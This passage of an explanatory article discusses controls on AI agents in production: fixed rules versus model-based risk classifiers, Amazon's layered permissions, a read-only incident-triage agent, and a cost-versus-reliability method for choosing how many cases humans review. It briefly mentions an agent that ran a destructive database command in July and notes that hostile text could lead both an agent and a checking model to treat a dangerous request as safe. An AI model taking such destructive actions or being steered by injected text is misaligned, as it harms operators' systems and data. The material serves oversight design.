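Fixed rules can block an action whatever the agent's reasoning. AWS recommends using ordinary rules to sort actions into risk levels, instead of a language model that has read the same untrusted text as the agent, because hostile text could lead both models to treat a dangerous request as safe. Brandwine describes three layers at Amazon: fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions generated for the current task. Rules cover only the actions someone anticipated, so a ban on commands named `drop` and `truncate`, which remove or empty tables, would not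 have blocked the July command. Antipov's list of commands that need confirmation includes `prisma migrate`, but the list appeared after the accident.

All these restrictions also prevent some useful work. A read-only agent can't roll back a release at 3 a.m., and an agent with access only to a test database can't repair the live one.

### A read-only agent for incident triage

Amazon's Kiro team accepts that tradeoff and gives its triage agent read-only access to production accounts for investigating alarms. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. If the team required approval for all the others, a person would have to review 31 of every 1,000 calls, which would make careful review much more practical.

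Somarouthu describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when a model's replies were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, narrowing the cause to a software bug or a problem with adding capacity. The engineer on call read the analysis and replied with one sentence. Each claim in the diagnosis linked to the query behind it, so an engineer who doubted a claim could check the data instead of asking the agent whether it was sure.

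In another investigation, the agent matched every error to the group of servers that had handled the request and found that two groups accounted for 96.5% of the errors, although the alarm had looked like a shortage affecting the whole model. For ambiguous cases, the system asks models from three companies the same question and collects more evidence when they disagree.

Somarouthu works on Kiro, so this is a company's account of its own product. The examples are successes, and the post doesn't give the share of diagnoses that were correct. It mentions hundreds of corrections against thousands of completed runs, but engineers can correct only the mistakes they notice, and one correction may cover several runs.

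A wrong correction could bias all future diagnoses in the same way, because the system adds each correction to every later session. Somarouthu acknowledges that this process has failed, and that the software for collecting lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. Read-only access would not have prevented that, and it would not stop an engineer from acting on a bad diagnosis, as happened with the outdated wiki.

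### How much review an agent needs

A team that keeps some human review still has to decide how much. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, treat this as an optimization problem. A review policy *π* specifies which cases go to a person. *R*(*π*) is the share of cases that the agent and the reviewers together get right, *C*(*π*) is the total cost, including the reviewers' time, and *Y* is the required reliability. The team chooses the policy that solves:

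minimize *C*(*π*) subject to *R*(*π*) ≥ *Y*

It selects the policy on one set of cases, then tests that policy unchanged on another. If no policy reaches the target, the agent isn't ready for that job under any kind of review considered.

Chatrath and colleagues applied the method to 16 agent systems and 750 audits of hospital records. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Over 1,000 cases, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews despite its slightly higher score. A policy selected the cases for review, so the difference depends on how well each agent's signals, such as its stated confidence, identify its mistakes.

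Both review rates are surprisingly high for a gain of three or four percentage points. If reviewers never made mistakes, checking a random 12% or 13% of cases would be enough for that gain on average. The higher figures presumably allow for reviewer mistakes, statistical uncertainty or a stricter definition of success.

Medical audits are also simpler to supervise than production systems, because a reviewer can correct a finished audit before anyone relies on it. Chatrath and colleagues could therefore compare review policies by replaying saved results. Saved results are not enough for production incidents, because they don't show what an agent would have done next if a person had refused its command partway through. A team would have to rerun or simulate the incident under each policy, with the refusals included.
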